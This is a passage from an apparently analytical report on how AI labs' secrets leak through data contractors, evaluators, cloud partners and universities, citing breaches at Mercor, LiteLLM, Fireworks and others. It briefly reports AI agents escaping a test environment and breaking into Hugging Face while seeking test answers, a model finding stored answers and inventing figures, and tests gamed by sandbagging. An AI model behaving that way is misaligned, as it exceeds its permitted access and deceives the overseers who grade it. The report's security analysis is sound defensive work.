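A customer without a model's weights can still query it many times and train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Feith cites an April 2026 White House statement that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling US frontier systems through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The same method would work against a startup's specialised model. A startup with only a few hundred customers might spot strange accounts more easily, but only if it checked for them.

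Sometimes the attacker is more interested in the startup's customers, and access to them may be worth far more than the startup's security budget. The Center warns that foreign actors may target startups because they supply the government or critical industries. Conant and Tilley raise a similar concern about IT consultancies, whose staff often work inside several clients' systems, so one false hire could reach all of them. Poisoned software can similarly spread from supplier to customer. The attacker may want money or technology, depending on the customer.

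A foreign intelligence service can spy on startup staff more easily when they travel to its own territory. The Center says hostile actors can operate more easily overseas than in the United States, and cites Russia, where communications providers must install equipment that lets the security service monitor traffic covertly. An attacker interested in technology could get files from a laptop, passwords, or information a founder shares over dinner.

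A large lab can send someone who knows only what the meeting requires and lend them a clean laptop. The founder of a ten-person company knows almost everything about the business and is more likely to bring their everyday laptop. The Center describes this risk but gives no cases, so there is much less evidence for it than for false job applicants.

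## What do data contractors know about the labs they serve?

A data contractor knows what a lab wants its next model to do better, and often what the current model gets wrong. It has to, because a doctor or an accountant can't write useful training material until someone explains what the lab is after. The work usually has four steps:

1. The lab picks an ability to improve and writes a task sheet, which describes the examples it wants and the rules for grading them.
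2. The contractor recruits people who know the subject. Mercor, a company in San Francisco, hires experts in fields from medicine to literature, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.
3. The experts write tasks and answers, or grade answers that a model has produced.
4. The lab trains a model on the results, looks at what improved, and then orders more or changes the sheet.

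In the simplest kind of training, the model learns to imitate the experts' answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, a grader scores each attempt against the experts' rules, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The paperwork for reinforcement learning reveals more, because it contains the exact rules for what the lab will reward.

### What a task sheet gives away

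In this invented example, a lab wants its model to do accounting, and the contractor gives every accountant on the project the instruction sheet below.

| Instruction on the sheet | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|
| Write tasks in which the model balances a company's books from 40 to 60 files. Each should take an accountant six to twelve hours. | The lab wants to sell accounting agents that can work unaided for a full day. |
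| Keep a task only if our model fails at least six of eight attempts. | The model is still unreliable at this work, and the lab can run each task many times. |
| Score: +10 for the correct balance, +5 for reporting the missing invoice, −15 for making up a figure. | The model makes up figures, and the lab minds this more than a wrong balance. |
| Never store the answer in the same folder as the task. The model has been finding it. | The model cheats when it can, so some of the lab's earlier results may be too good. |
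| Set aside 400 tasks that must never go into training. | The lab is building a private test. |
| Deliver 4,000 tasks by 30 June, at $140 an hour. A German version will follow. | The schedule, the budget and perhaps the next market. |

If each task takes nine hours to write, the experts' pay alone comes to about $5 million (4,000 × 9 × $140). A competitor can tell from that figure how high a priority accounting is for the lab.

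The scoring rule is probably the most useful line on the sheet. Suppose the model attempts one task twice. On the first attempt it reaches the correct balance but makes up a figure, and scores −5 (10 − 15). On the second it gets the balance wrong but reports the missing invoice, and scores 5. Training will push the model towards the second answer. Anyone who reads the sheet learns that the lab scores an honest failure above a correct answer that contains an invented number, and could use the same rule in their own training that week.

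Other inferences are less certain. Running each task eight times fits reinforcement learning, but a lab might do the same for an ordinary test. The German version could be part of a plan for the German market or one manager's experiment. The sheet also leaves out most of the training recipe, including the model's size, the training algorithm and the other training data, and it doesn't show whether the project worked.

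Someone with several versions of the sheet could fill in some of those gaps. If the July version drops the penalty for made-up figures, the lab has probably fixed the problem. If the project disappears after a month, it probably failed, and a competitor can avoid spending the $5 million.

Sheets about safety may be the most dangerous to lose. If a lab asks chemists for questions that its model should refuse but currently answers, their finished work is a list of failures in the model's safeguards. An attacker could use it immediately, without training a model.

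Few people at a contractor can see all of this. An expert, or a spy who signs up as one, sees the sheet for one project, and a project manager sees one customer's projects. The people who run the contractor's computers can probably reach every customer's files, and a hacker with an administrator's password may be able to do the same.

### One contractor, several rival labs

"Every customer" can mean most of the leading labs. Mercor's clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). In the earlier payoff example, if the contractor held equally valuable material from four labs instead of one, the payoff from attacking it would rise from 10.5 to 46.5, with no change in its defences. The attacker could also compare the labs' orders. If three labs are buying accounting tasks and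 the fourth is buying something none of the others are, the fourth order may interest the attacker most.

Know-how can also move between labs without a theft. A contractor that has learned from one customer how to write good grading rules will still have that skill when it works for the next. Mercor's chief executive presents something close to this as a selling point in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Foody (2026) writes that frontier labs and ordinary businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Foody is describing labs and businesses, not two labs, but the learning probably carries over between labs too. Mercor's newer customers also include developers of open models, some of which compete with the labs.

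Labs seem to worry about contractors' conflicts of interest. After Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, one of Mercor's competitors, other labs cut ties with Scale and Mercor benefited, according to Data Phoenix. OpenAI was among those winding down work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). A similar conflict could arise at Mercor. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* describes talks about an investment by Nvidia, which uses Mercor's data to develop open models.

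### A workforce the lab never meets

Data Phoenix reports that in late 2025 Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors an average of $85 an hour, and over $1.5 million a day in total. That works out to about 17,600 hours a day, or 35 minutes per person, so most of them must have been working a few hours a week or waiting between projects. By November 2026 Mercor counted more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, though most of them have presumably never seen a lab's task sheet.

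A lab that vets its own employees strictly may know nothing about the experts its data contractors hire. It buys finished work from the contractor, and the data may identify an expert only by a number. The experts work remotely for short periods, and many will be on another company's project by the following month. If one of them starts asking odd questions, nobody is likely to notice, whereas a colleague at a small firm might.

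Contractors check applicants. Mercor's privacy policy covers CVs, work history, and interview recordings, transcripts and images, according to TechInformed. Material in the lawsuits against Mercor also includes facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers, as Bindley (2026) reports in *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*.

These checks are fairly narrow. A passport check can show that a document looks genuine and belongs to a real person. Matching a face to the passport shows that this person was probably in front of the camera that day. An interview tests whether the person knows some accounting. Screenshots record what was on the monitor, but not a phone pointed at it.

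These checks cannot show who else a person works for. An accountant with a real passport and real qualifications who also works for a foreign intelligence service would pass them all. Contractors also have difficulty knowing who uses an account after the first day. The owner can pass the face check and then give the login to someone else, and even if the contractor repeats the check every week, the owner can return to take it.

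The best evidence that people help others hold remote jobs under false identities comes from the North Korean schemes. No reliable count exists of sold or shared accounts at data contractors, which have little reason to publicize the problem. But $85 an hour is very good pay in most of the world, so a person whose country or qualifications rule them out might well buy a share of somebody else's account. Most buyers would want only the wages, but a spy could use the same market, and the contractor's records would show the account holder's name instead of the spy's.

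### Documents that anyone could open

Outsiders can sometimes read a contractor's project files without an account. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI was managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, a system contractors called "incredibly janky". Its reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages of instructions, training data and other project material, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google.

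This was a choice about convenience more than a technical failure. When thousands of short-term workers need a manual by the next morning, a public link saves the contractor from setting up and later removing permissions for each of them. But the link keeps working after a worker leaves, and it works for anyone else who has it, including a competitor or a reporter. The file's owner usually can't tell who has read it, so an attacker can read it with almost no effort and almost no risk of being caught.

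Outsiders could also edit some of the files, which could corrupt the training data. In the hypothetical accounting project, an outsider could change the score for made-up figures from −15 to +15. If nobody noticed, the experts would follow the new rule and the lab would pay for data that taught its model to invent numbers. Reviewers would probably catch a change that crude, but they might miss a subtle one. Business Insider found that outsiders could have read or altered Scale's files, but it did not establish that a spy or competitor did.

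### How attackers reached Mercor

The breach at Mercor was a supply-chain attack that started two steps away from the company, with Trivy, a program that checks software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to an Aqua Security advisory cited by TechInformed. One of Trivy's users was LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programmers connect an application to more than 100 AI models through one interface.

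LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) sets out what its developers think happened next. The attackers probably obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through Trivy. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public store from which programmers download software written in Python. (Several later accounts, including The Next Web's, date this to 27 March, which is when the same campaign reached a different package.)

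The malicious code searched a computer for passwords and keys to cloud accounts, servers and databases, then sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. In one of the two versions, it ran whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM.

LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but the time that NHS Digital, the British health service's technology body, gives for PyPI's quarantine implies three hours. Programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM nearly 95 million times a month, which averages about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes and almost 400,000 in three hours. Many of those downloads would have been harmless, since companies that specify an older version do not receive a new one automatically. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated summary, puts the number of affected organisations at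 more than 2,500.

A group called TeamPCP carried out the attack on LiteLLM. According to research by Wiz, summarised in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), the group uses an automatic tool to test which stolen keys still work, and within 24 hours it starts exploring the cloud accounts they open. A company that took two days to notice the problem and change its keys was probably too late.

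On 31 March, Mercor became the first organisation to confirm officially that it was among the victims. By then Lapsus$, an older gang that steals data and demands money for it, had claimed to have Mercor's files. Wiz's researchers believe TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, according to Nolan. A desire to extort money would explain everything the two groups did in public, and either could have picked Mercor from a long list of working passwords without any interest in AI.

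### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

Mercor disclosed very little in its statements at the time. Much of what later articles present as fact comes from the hackers or from people suing the company.

| Question | Mercor, by early April 2026 | Claims by others |
|---|---|---|
| Did the LiteLLM attack affect Mercor? | Yes, as "one of thousands of companies" | No dispute |
| How did the intruders get into its systems? | No details | Reportedly with a stolen login for its VPN, which lets staff connect from outside |
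| Did they take data? | Declined to say | Lapsus$ claimed about four terabytes |
| Did they take customers' material? | Declined to say | Unconfirmed reports of customers' datasets and project details |
| How many people did it affect? | No figure | More than 40,000, according to a lawsuit |

Hartman itemises the fullest version of the Lapsus$ claim, which lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports a claim of only "hundreds of gigabytes". The gang published samples that appeared to include workplace chat messages from Slack, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some real data, but they can't confirm the total.

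About 72% of the itemised stolen data is interviews and identity documents. Mercor had collected these to verify its workers' identities, but they would also help an impostor pass the same checks elsewhere, and workers can't change their faces as they could a stolen password.

The amount of data stolen is a poor guide to how much the labs lost. A thousand ten-page task sheets, saved as plain text, would take up roughly 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of 1% of four terabytes. If the thieves got the labs' instructions, they most likely found them in the chat messages and project files. TechInformed found that Mercor's help pages mention Slack, Airtable and Notion, all ordinary office software, as project tools.

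It is also unclear whether the data would help a competitor. The source code is for Mercor's own platform, so it would be more useful to another data contractor than to a lab. Task sheets go out of date as the model improves. A US lab that used stolen files would risk a ruinous lawsuit, although a company beyond the reach of US courts would have less to fear. Finished datasets would be the easiest to use, and in the accounting example they would save the buyer $5 million and several months. The Next Web's article argues that labs should worry more about their methods, because a competitor can recreate a dataset more easily than the thinking behind it. That worry is reasonable if someone steals a full set of task sheets covering many projects, but much less so if they get only a few scattered messages.

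### Meta's pause and the lawsuits

Meta paused its projects with Mercor indefinitely, The Next Web reported in early April, citing Wired. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic made no public comment. Pausing could protect only material that a lab had not yet sent and could not recover anything that had already leaked, which may be one reason OpenAI did not pause.

Lisa Gill filed the first class action against Mercor in a federal court in California on 1 April. She accuses the company of failing to maintain basic protections and seeks damages for everyone whose personal information the breach exposed, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. By 22 April there were at least seven such suits, Bindley reports. They concern workers' passports, interviews and other personal data, not the labs' secrets.

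According to ComplianceHub, one class action connects Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve, a compliance company at the centre of a scandal over allegedly fake security attestations. A security attestation is a report that a company's controls meet a recognised standard. Customers often accept one instead of inspecting a supplier themselves. If the allegations are true, some of the trust in this supply chain rested on reports with little evidence behind them.

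But a genuine attestation might not have prevented the breach either. An auditor typically checks whether a company has sensible procedures and followed them over some period. That provides little evidence of whether a library was safe to install on the morning of 24 March.

LiteLLM's later history also shows how hard this kind of attack is to stop. After March, its developers moved releases to a new system with isolated environments and stronger checks, and began signing their packaged versions so that customers could confirm their origin. On 21 October 2026, attackers got in again. LiteLLM reports that its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, so a valid signature was no protection. The malware also reached the official packaged version, whose users had been safe in March. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would have avoided both attacks,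 but a company that always waits will also install urgent security fixes late.

### A doubled valuation

The breach does not appear to have hurt Mercor much. Investors had valued the company at $10 billion in October 2025. By July 2026 it was in talks at $20 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. According to the headline, the breach had "cost it Meta", but Dina still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. In November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at the $20 billion valuation.

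The breach may still have lowered Mercor's valuation. Demand for expert data was growing very fast, and Mercor's annualised revenue had risen from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025. Without the breach, investors might have valued the company at $25 billion. Nobody can know the actual figure, but growth was enough to offset any loss.

The lawsuits could still be expensive, but they would probably cost Mercor far less than it is worth. As an illustration, if Mercor paid $200 to each of 40,000 people, the bill would be $8 million, or 0.04% of its $20 billion value. Even $5,000 each would come to only 1%. A weaker company might not survive such a bill. Sama, a data contractor that used to work for Meta and OpenAI, is liquidating and has blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

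Investors were buying a share of Mercor's profits, and a leaked task sheet mostly harms the lab that wrote it, so they were not necessarily being careless. The labs have a reason to punish weak security but few good ways to do it. A lab that leaves loses access to thousands of experts in the middle of its projects, and the next contractor may use the same software and the same kind of workforce. Several labs reportedly left Scale after Meta bought into it, when Mercor was available to take the work. That suggests labs will accept the disruption of switching when they think a competitor has a stake in their supplier. Meta is the only customer publicly known to have stopped work with Mercor after the breach.

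## What can be stolen from outside evaluators and cloud partners?

Outside evaluators have to use a lab's model, often before anyone else outside the lab, and a cloud partner may have the model's full weights on its machines. A data contractor, by contrast, can work for a lab for years without touching its models.

### What evaluators hold

An evaluator that checks a model for dangerous abilities has four things a spy might want:

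- Access to an unreleased model, usually through a login or key. A thief could use the model or train another one on its answers. Labs sometimes give evaluators a version with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal can hide an ability, and that version is the worst one to lose.
- Unpublished results. These show how good the next model is, and what it still gets wrong, while competitors are guessing.
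- The tests. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs hard questions and correct answers, so the test is dangerous in its own right. A developer that got hold of it could also train a model to pass, or to fail if a low score would make the model easier to release.
- Knowledge of unpatched weaknesses. If an evaluator has found wording that gets past a model's safeguards, a thief can use the same wording until the lab fixes the problem.

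Some stolen information goes out of date quickly. A lab can cancel a stolen key within minutes if it knows about the theft, and results stop being secret once customers can measure the model themselves. But a good test may take months to write, and evaluators reuse it, so a stolen copy could spoil their results for years.

### Deep access or few access points

The more an evaluator can do with a model, the more its results mean. Take a lab that wants to know whether its new model could help someone break into a power company. It could give the evaluator any of these:

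1. The finished product. If the model refuses to help, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked on those questions, but very little about the ability behind them.
2. A version without safeguards, with its written reasoning visible. A failure is now better evidence that the model can't do the task, though it may not have tried its best.
3. Permission to train the model further on hacking. This shows what a determined thief could get out of it.
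4. The weights. Researchers can then look inside the model for signs of an ability that it does not show in its answers.

With the first three, the weights can stay on the lab's machines, and the lab can cut off the evaluator's access at any time. The fourth creates a second copy of the weights to guard, which nobody can recall once a thief has it.

Security advice, by contrast, is to keep a model in a few places and let few people access it. The table uses invented numbers to show the conflict. In this example, each evaluator has a 40% chance of finding a particular serious flaw and gives ten people a login. An attacker has a 0.5% chance of stealing any one login during the test.

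| Evaluators | Logins | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance that an attacker gets a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% | 22% |

Five evaluators are much more likely than one to find the flaw, but they also make the attacker more than four times as likely to get in. The lab can reduce that risk by cutting logins instead of evaluators. If only three people at each organisation need to use the model, five evaluators need 15 logins, and the attacker's chance falls to 7% without weakening the test.

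Labs and evaluators find it harder to agree on records. The lab's security staff want a full record of what everyone with a login does so they can notice a thief, but an evaluator with a secret test wants the lab to keep no record at all. Questions sent to a model remotely pass through the lab's computers, and if they end up in the next model's training data, even by accident, the test becomes much less useful. Each side has to show the other a secret, and measures that better protect the model generally leave the test more exposed.

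### One testing vendor at three labs

Several labs may also depend on the same evaluator. In August 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) linked incidents at the three companies to one supplier, reportedly Irregular, which tests AI models' security and hacking abilities.

The best known of these incidents involved OpenAI, which announced in July that its AI agents had escaped an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models.

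The intruder was an AI system that was apparently looking for the answers to the test it was taking, so none of this is evidence of espionage. But the three incidents suggest that labs depend on the same vendors, and one mistake in a vendor's set-up can affect every lab that uses it. A spy who got a job at such a vendor might learn about several unreleased models at once, much as a spy at Mercor could have compared several labs' orders.

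Giving each lab its own vendor would reduce what any one theft reveals, but it isn't necessarily better. Few firms can do this kind of testing, and one with three large customers can afford security staff that three smaller firms could not. Splitting the work would also give an attacker three firms to try.

A third party was also involved when people used Anthropic's Mythos model without authorisation in April 2026. Unauthorised use is less serious than the theft of weights, because the lab still has the only copy of the weights and can close the account. But the lab has to find out first, and may depend on the third party to notice the unauthorised use.

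Companies that build on the labs' models are similarly exposed through the software they use for testing. Braintrust sells a platform for companies to evaluate their own AI products. It does not test labs' unreleased models, but it stores the keys its customers use to access AI models. In May 2026 hackers got into one of its accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and probably obtained some of those keys, SecurityWeek reports. Braintrust learned of suspicious behaviour on 4 May and emailed its customers the next day.

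### What cloud partners hold

A cloud partner may have much more than a key to the model.

| Material | Why the cloud partner has it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | It trains or runs the model | Run the model, strip out its safeguards or train it further |
| Prompts and answers | Every request passes through its machines | Read customers' code, plans and documents |
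| Records of agents' work | Customers store them to train or check their models | Copy how the agent solves problems, and look for passwords |
| Customers' keys | Its jobs need to fetch data from customers' other systems | Enter those systems |

A trace, the record of an AI agent's work on a job, can reveal more than people expect. An agent fixing a bug may open 30 files, run a dozen commands and read a settings file that happens to contain a password, and the trace can include all of this in order. Few people would paste a settings file into a chat window, but an agent may read one without its user noticing.

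A single break-in could also expose a company's keys to several AI providers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives the example of LiteLLM, the library behind the Mercor breach. A company that sends all its AI requests through LiteLLM may keep its keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers there.

Not every cloud partner has a frontier lab's weights. Many newer ones are inference providers, which run models and send back the answers. They mostly offer open models, whose weights anyone can download, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing those. The secrets these providers hold are their customers' own versions of the models and the data used to make them.

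### Two break-ins at Fireworks and incidents at three customers

Fireworks AI is an inference provider that also trains custom models for companies such as Uber. It had 304 employees in October 2026, according to Bordeaux (2026), and more than 10,000 customers, or about 33 per employee. Fireworks (2026) said in a funding announcement that it processed more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day.

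On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials. In its first notice, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Fireworks said the intruder had reached passwords and keys that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. It said it had no evidence of access to models or datasets.

As the investigation continued, Fireworks reported on 9 November that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a few accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In a second break-in, an attacker got into an outside cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks, itself a cloud partner to its customers. On 24 October, the attacker used that access to reach those machines and more customer data.

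"Incomplete" could mean a half-trained model, which runs and which a thief could finish training, or part of a weights file, which is close to useless without the rest. The models belonged to customers, and nothing in Fireworks' notices suggests that a frontier lab's weights were among them.

Uber, Cursor and Notion each trace an incident of their own to Fireworks.

The cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks contained drivers' licence data. According to David's summary of Uber's notice to state officials, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read that data on 7 October. The access didn't trigger Uber's alerts, presumably because a supplier reading files it is allowed to read looks normal. Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Fireworks had found the misuse on 6 October, and a warning that day might have prevented the theft, though a company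 in the first hours of an investigation rarely knows which customers to call.

At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, the damage spread further. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes a chain of thefts in which each one opened the way to the next:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding agents' traces, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models. An attacker obtained the key and copied data from the store.
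2. A few traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into online tools that Cursor's staff used, and from there reached archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
3. On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in Cursor's store for add-ons. It stayed there for about 11 hours.

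Up to 5,000 people may have received the malicious copy. Anthropic's name helped deliver the malware to programmers, although the company had not published the copy and the attack did not exploit a flaw in its product.

Cursor had made the key read-only so that Fireworks could read the store but not change it. This didn't help, because the data the attacker read included other keys, even though fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had credentials in the exposed traces.

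Notion, which makes software for documents and notes, had the slowest warning. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first contacted the company on 2 November about a small dataset that turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted everything it had there on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that attackers might also have customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data they had reached. The data included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI, affecting fewer than 1% of workspaces. Most transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, but the contents could still identify the source, for example if a chat discussed a named company's unreleased product.

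Notion moved quickly, but deleting files at a supplier does not remove copies that a thief already has. The case also shows a gap in zero data retention, a popular privacy setting under which a provider promises not to store the prompts and answers that pass through it. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks applies this setting by default to its main services and has found no evidence that live prompts or answers leaked. Notion's transcripts were for a feature that analysed how customers use AI, so they had probably reached Fireworks as a stored dataset, which a promise about live traffic would not cover.

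David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to the three incidents. Cursor has not said when its key was stolen, so either of the October break-ins could have exposed it.

The motive was probably money. Fireworks blames a known criminal group for the early October break-in and says it was part of a wave of LLMjacking, in which thieves take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's researchers describe victims who were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some whose charges reached $1 million before they shut the thieves out (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Such thieves want keys, but the keys here were stored near datasets and unfinished models, so the group also ended up with material that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service might want.

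A breach exposes less when the supplier holds less sensitive data. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI. After noticing the intruder, Mixpanel took 16 days to give OpenAI the affected data, far longer than Fireworks took to warn Uber. But OpenAI reported that the theft exposed no chats, passwords or keys. The attacker got some customers' profile details and had no obvious way to go further.

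### Bait in two million prompts

A customer normally can't tell whether someone at a provider is reading its prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, found a way to check. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing traceable bait to widely used AI services.

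The bait included unique web links, passwords and working AWS keys to empty accounts. The team put each item in a single prompt to a single provider and never reused the item, according to Faisal (2026) in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. Dragos also controlled the systems the bait led to. If anyone tried a password, the team could look up the prompt that had contained it and see which provider had received it.

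The experiment needed so many prompts because thieves may copy a service's traffic only briefly. Two million prompts over about 140 days is roughly 14,000 a day. If Dragos had spread them evenly over 50 services (an invented number), each service would have received about 12 an hour, and a thief who copied one service's traffic for ten minutes would have got about two.

Three kinds of user took the bait, as Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports.

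Intruders used bait stolen from three hosting providers, none of which knew about the theft until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated to mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, which is a safe assumption because they had no way to tell bait from ordinary traffic.

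Some companies resell access to models, and their customers' prompts pass through their systems, so they can collect this data without a break-in. Some of these resellers kept the prompts and used their contents.

A Chinese AI lab also used some of the bait. It may have bought prompts from a reseller, or a reseller may have quietly passed requests to the lab to answer. The lab's use of the bait doesn't show which of these happened, or that the lab stole anything or worked for a government.

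Many of the leaked prompts were sent with a request for zero data retention. That request is only an instruction to the provider not to store the prompt, so it offers no protection against an intruder who copies the prompt as it arrives or a reseller who ignores the instruction.

Use of the AWS keys is the strongest evidence. Nobody enters a long random key by accident, and an intruder who then tries to create new users clearly has malicious intent. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence, because a safety scanner or a program that collects training data may open links automatically.

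Even a used key identifies only the provider that Dragos sent the prompt to, not exactly where the theft happened. If that provider rented its machines from someone else, as Fireworks did, or sent its logs to an outside firm, the theft may have happened there instead.

Dragos could also detect only thieves who tried the bait keys. A criminal who wants to resell access has to try them, but an intelligence officer who wants to know what a company is building can read the prompts without trying the keys. The three breaches are therefore a minimum, and the experiment was least likely to catch the most careful spies. The count also isn't a breach rate, since three breached providers would be much more alarming out of ten than out of 300.

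Dragos sells security services, including threat detection and incident response, and Moore uses the article's full title to tell companies that they need this kind of bait. But OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, acted on the findings even though it had good commercial reasons to dispute them. It removed three providers from its platform and withdrew the zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses to which it sends requests. Some of these actions were only precautions. OpenRouter said that nobody had breached its own systems (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*).

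### Large clouds and newer ones

The largest cloud companies may well be better defended than the labs and startups that rent from them. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) describes research Amazon published that February on a small group of hackers, possibly one person, that had used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries within five weeks. A company with 304 employees is unlikely to have a team that studies attacks on other people's firewalls. The research doesn't show how well Amazon protects its own customers, but a company that sees attacks on this scale has a better chance of recognising one.

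On 21 October, Railway, a newer platform that hosts software for other companies, announced that an outsider may have read its customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program loads when it starts, and they often include keys. Railway told every customer to change their keys immediately, but it had paused all deployments, so customers could not release new versions of their software. Trigger.dev, another newer but smaller platform, disclosed a theft of environment variables on 1 November (Allam 2026, *Security Disclosure*). *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire 2026) includes these incidents in a series of attacks by hackers who steal access to AI models.

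In Railway's *Security Disclosure*, Cooper (2026) describes a series of attacks on platform companies "with the aim of compromising AI inference providers". If that is right, the attackers would take keys from a hosting platform, use them to get into an inference provider, and then take whatever its customers had left there, including any models. However, Cooper wrote this on the day of the discovery and gave no evidence for the attackers' aim.

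Fast growth probably makes young providers easier targets. Fireworks' daily traffic grew from 15 trillion tokens to more than 40 trillion in a year, and each new customer may bring another set of keys to protect. But these cases don't show how much safer a large provider is. Fireworks has not named the cloud company through which attackers reached its research machines, and that company could be a large one.

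Good defences at a cloud company also don't protect customers from their own mistakes. Part of OpenAI's July incident involved a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal told Fortune that nobody had compromised its platform.

A large cloud company may also be worth attacking despite its defences. In the payoff example, an attacker gained nothing on average by going after a lab's secret worth 100. Suppose a cloud company runs models for three such labs, and one break-in would reach all three secrets. Even if the attacker's chance of success fell from 5% to 3%, the cost rose to 5 and the chance of exposure rose to 50%, the average payoff would be 1.5 (9 − 5 − 2.5), slightly more than from attacking a single lab.

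Customers can punish a small provider more easily by leaving, because several companies run the same open models and a customer can switch without losing much. Cursor moved all its AI traffic off Fireworks, and Notion disconnected within a day of the first warning, whereas only Meta is known to have left Mercor. A frontier lab that trains its models in one cloud company's data centres would find it much harder to leave, because few other companies have enough chips to take the work. Investors seem less worried than customers. Fireworks was worth $17.5 billion in July, and by November, after both break-ins, it was discussing a new funding round that would value it at $30 billion to $40 billion.

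## Are university labs an easy target, or simply open?

Evaluators and cloud partners keep a lab's secrets under contract, but a university AI group gives most of its work away. Its members post their papers online, often with the code and sometimes with the trained model, because publications get them jobs and grants. A foreign competitor can legally download all of this, so there is nothing to steal. A spy would have to go after what the group holds back:

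- Unpublished results and code. These are usually secret only until the paper comes out. Failed experiments stay secret for longer, because most groups never publish them.
- Partners' confidential data. A hospital may share patient records with a group, or a company may share its designs, and both expect them to stay private after the paper appears.
- Access to computing clusters. Someone with a stolen login could train models on chips that export rules stop them from buying.
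- People. Some doctoral students will join frontier labs within a year or two. Nobody can copy their skills from a server, but an intelligence service can befriend a student now and ask for favours later.

The research itself may not be worth much to a thief, even if it is easy to take. Suppose a new method is worth 20 to a competitor who has it alone for two years, spread evenly over that time. If the group publishes after six months, stealing the method on the first day is worth only 5. If the odds and costs are the same as for an attack on the unhardened data contractor in the earlier example, the attacker's payoff is 0.5 (2 − 1 − 0.5), compared with 10.5 for the contractor's material. Data, logins and people keep their value longer, so they are probably better reasons to target a university.

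American politicians often treat open research and theft as one problem. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026), the head of the House committee on competition with China cites about 2,400 recent publications that involved both Pentagon funding and Chinese institutions. The committee found another 4,350 or so that involved the Department of Energy and Chinese entities. More than half of each set had links to China's defence research. These findings may be a good reason to change what the government funds, but the researchers chose to publish this work, so better passwords or vetting would not have kept it from China.

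### Why protection is thin

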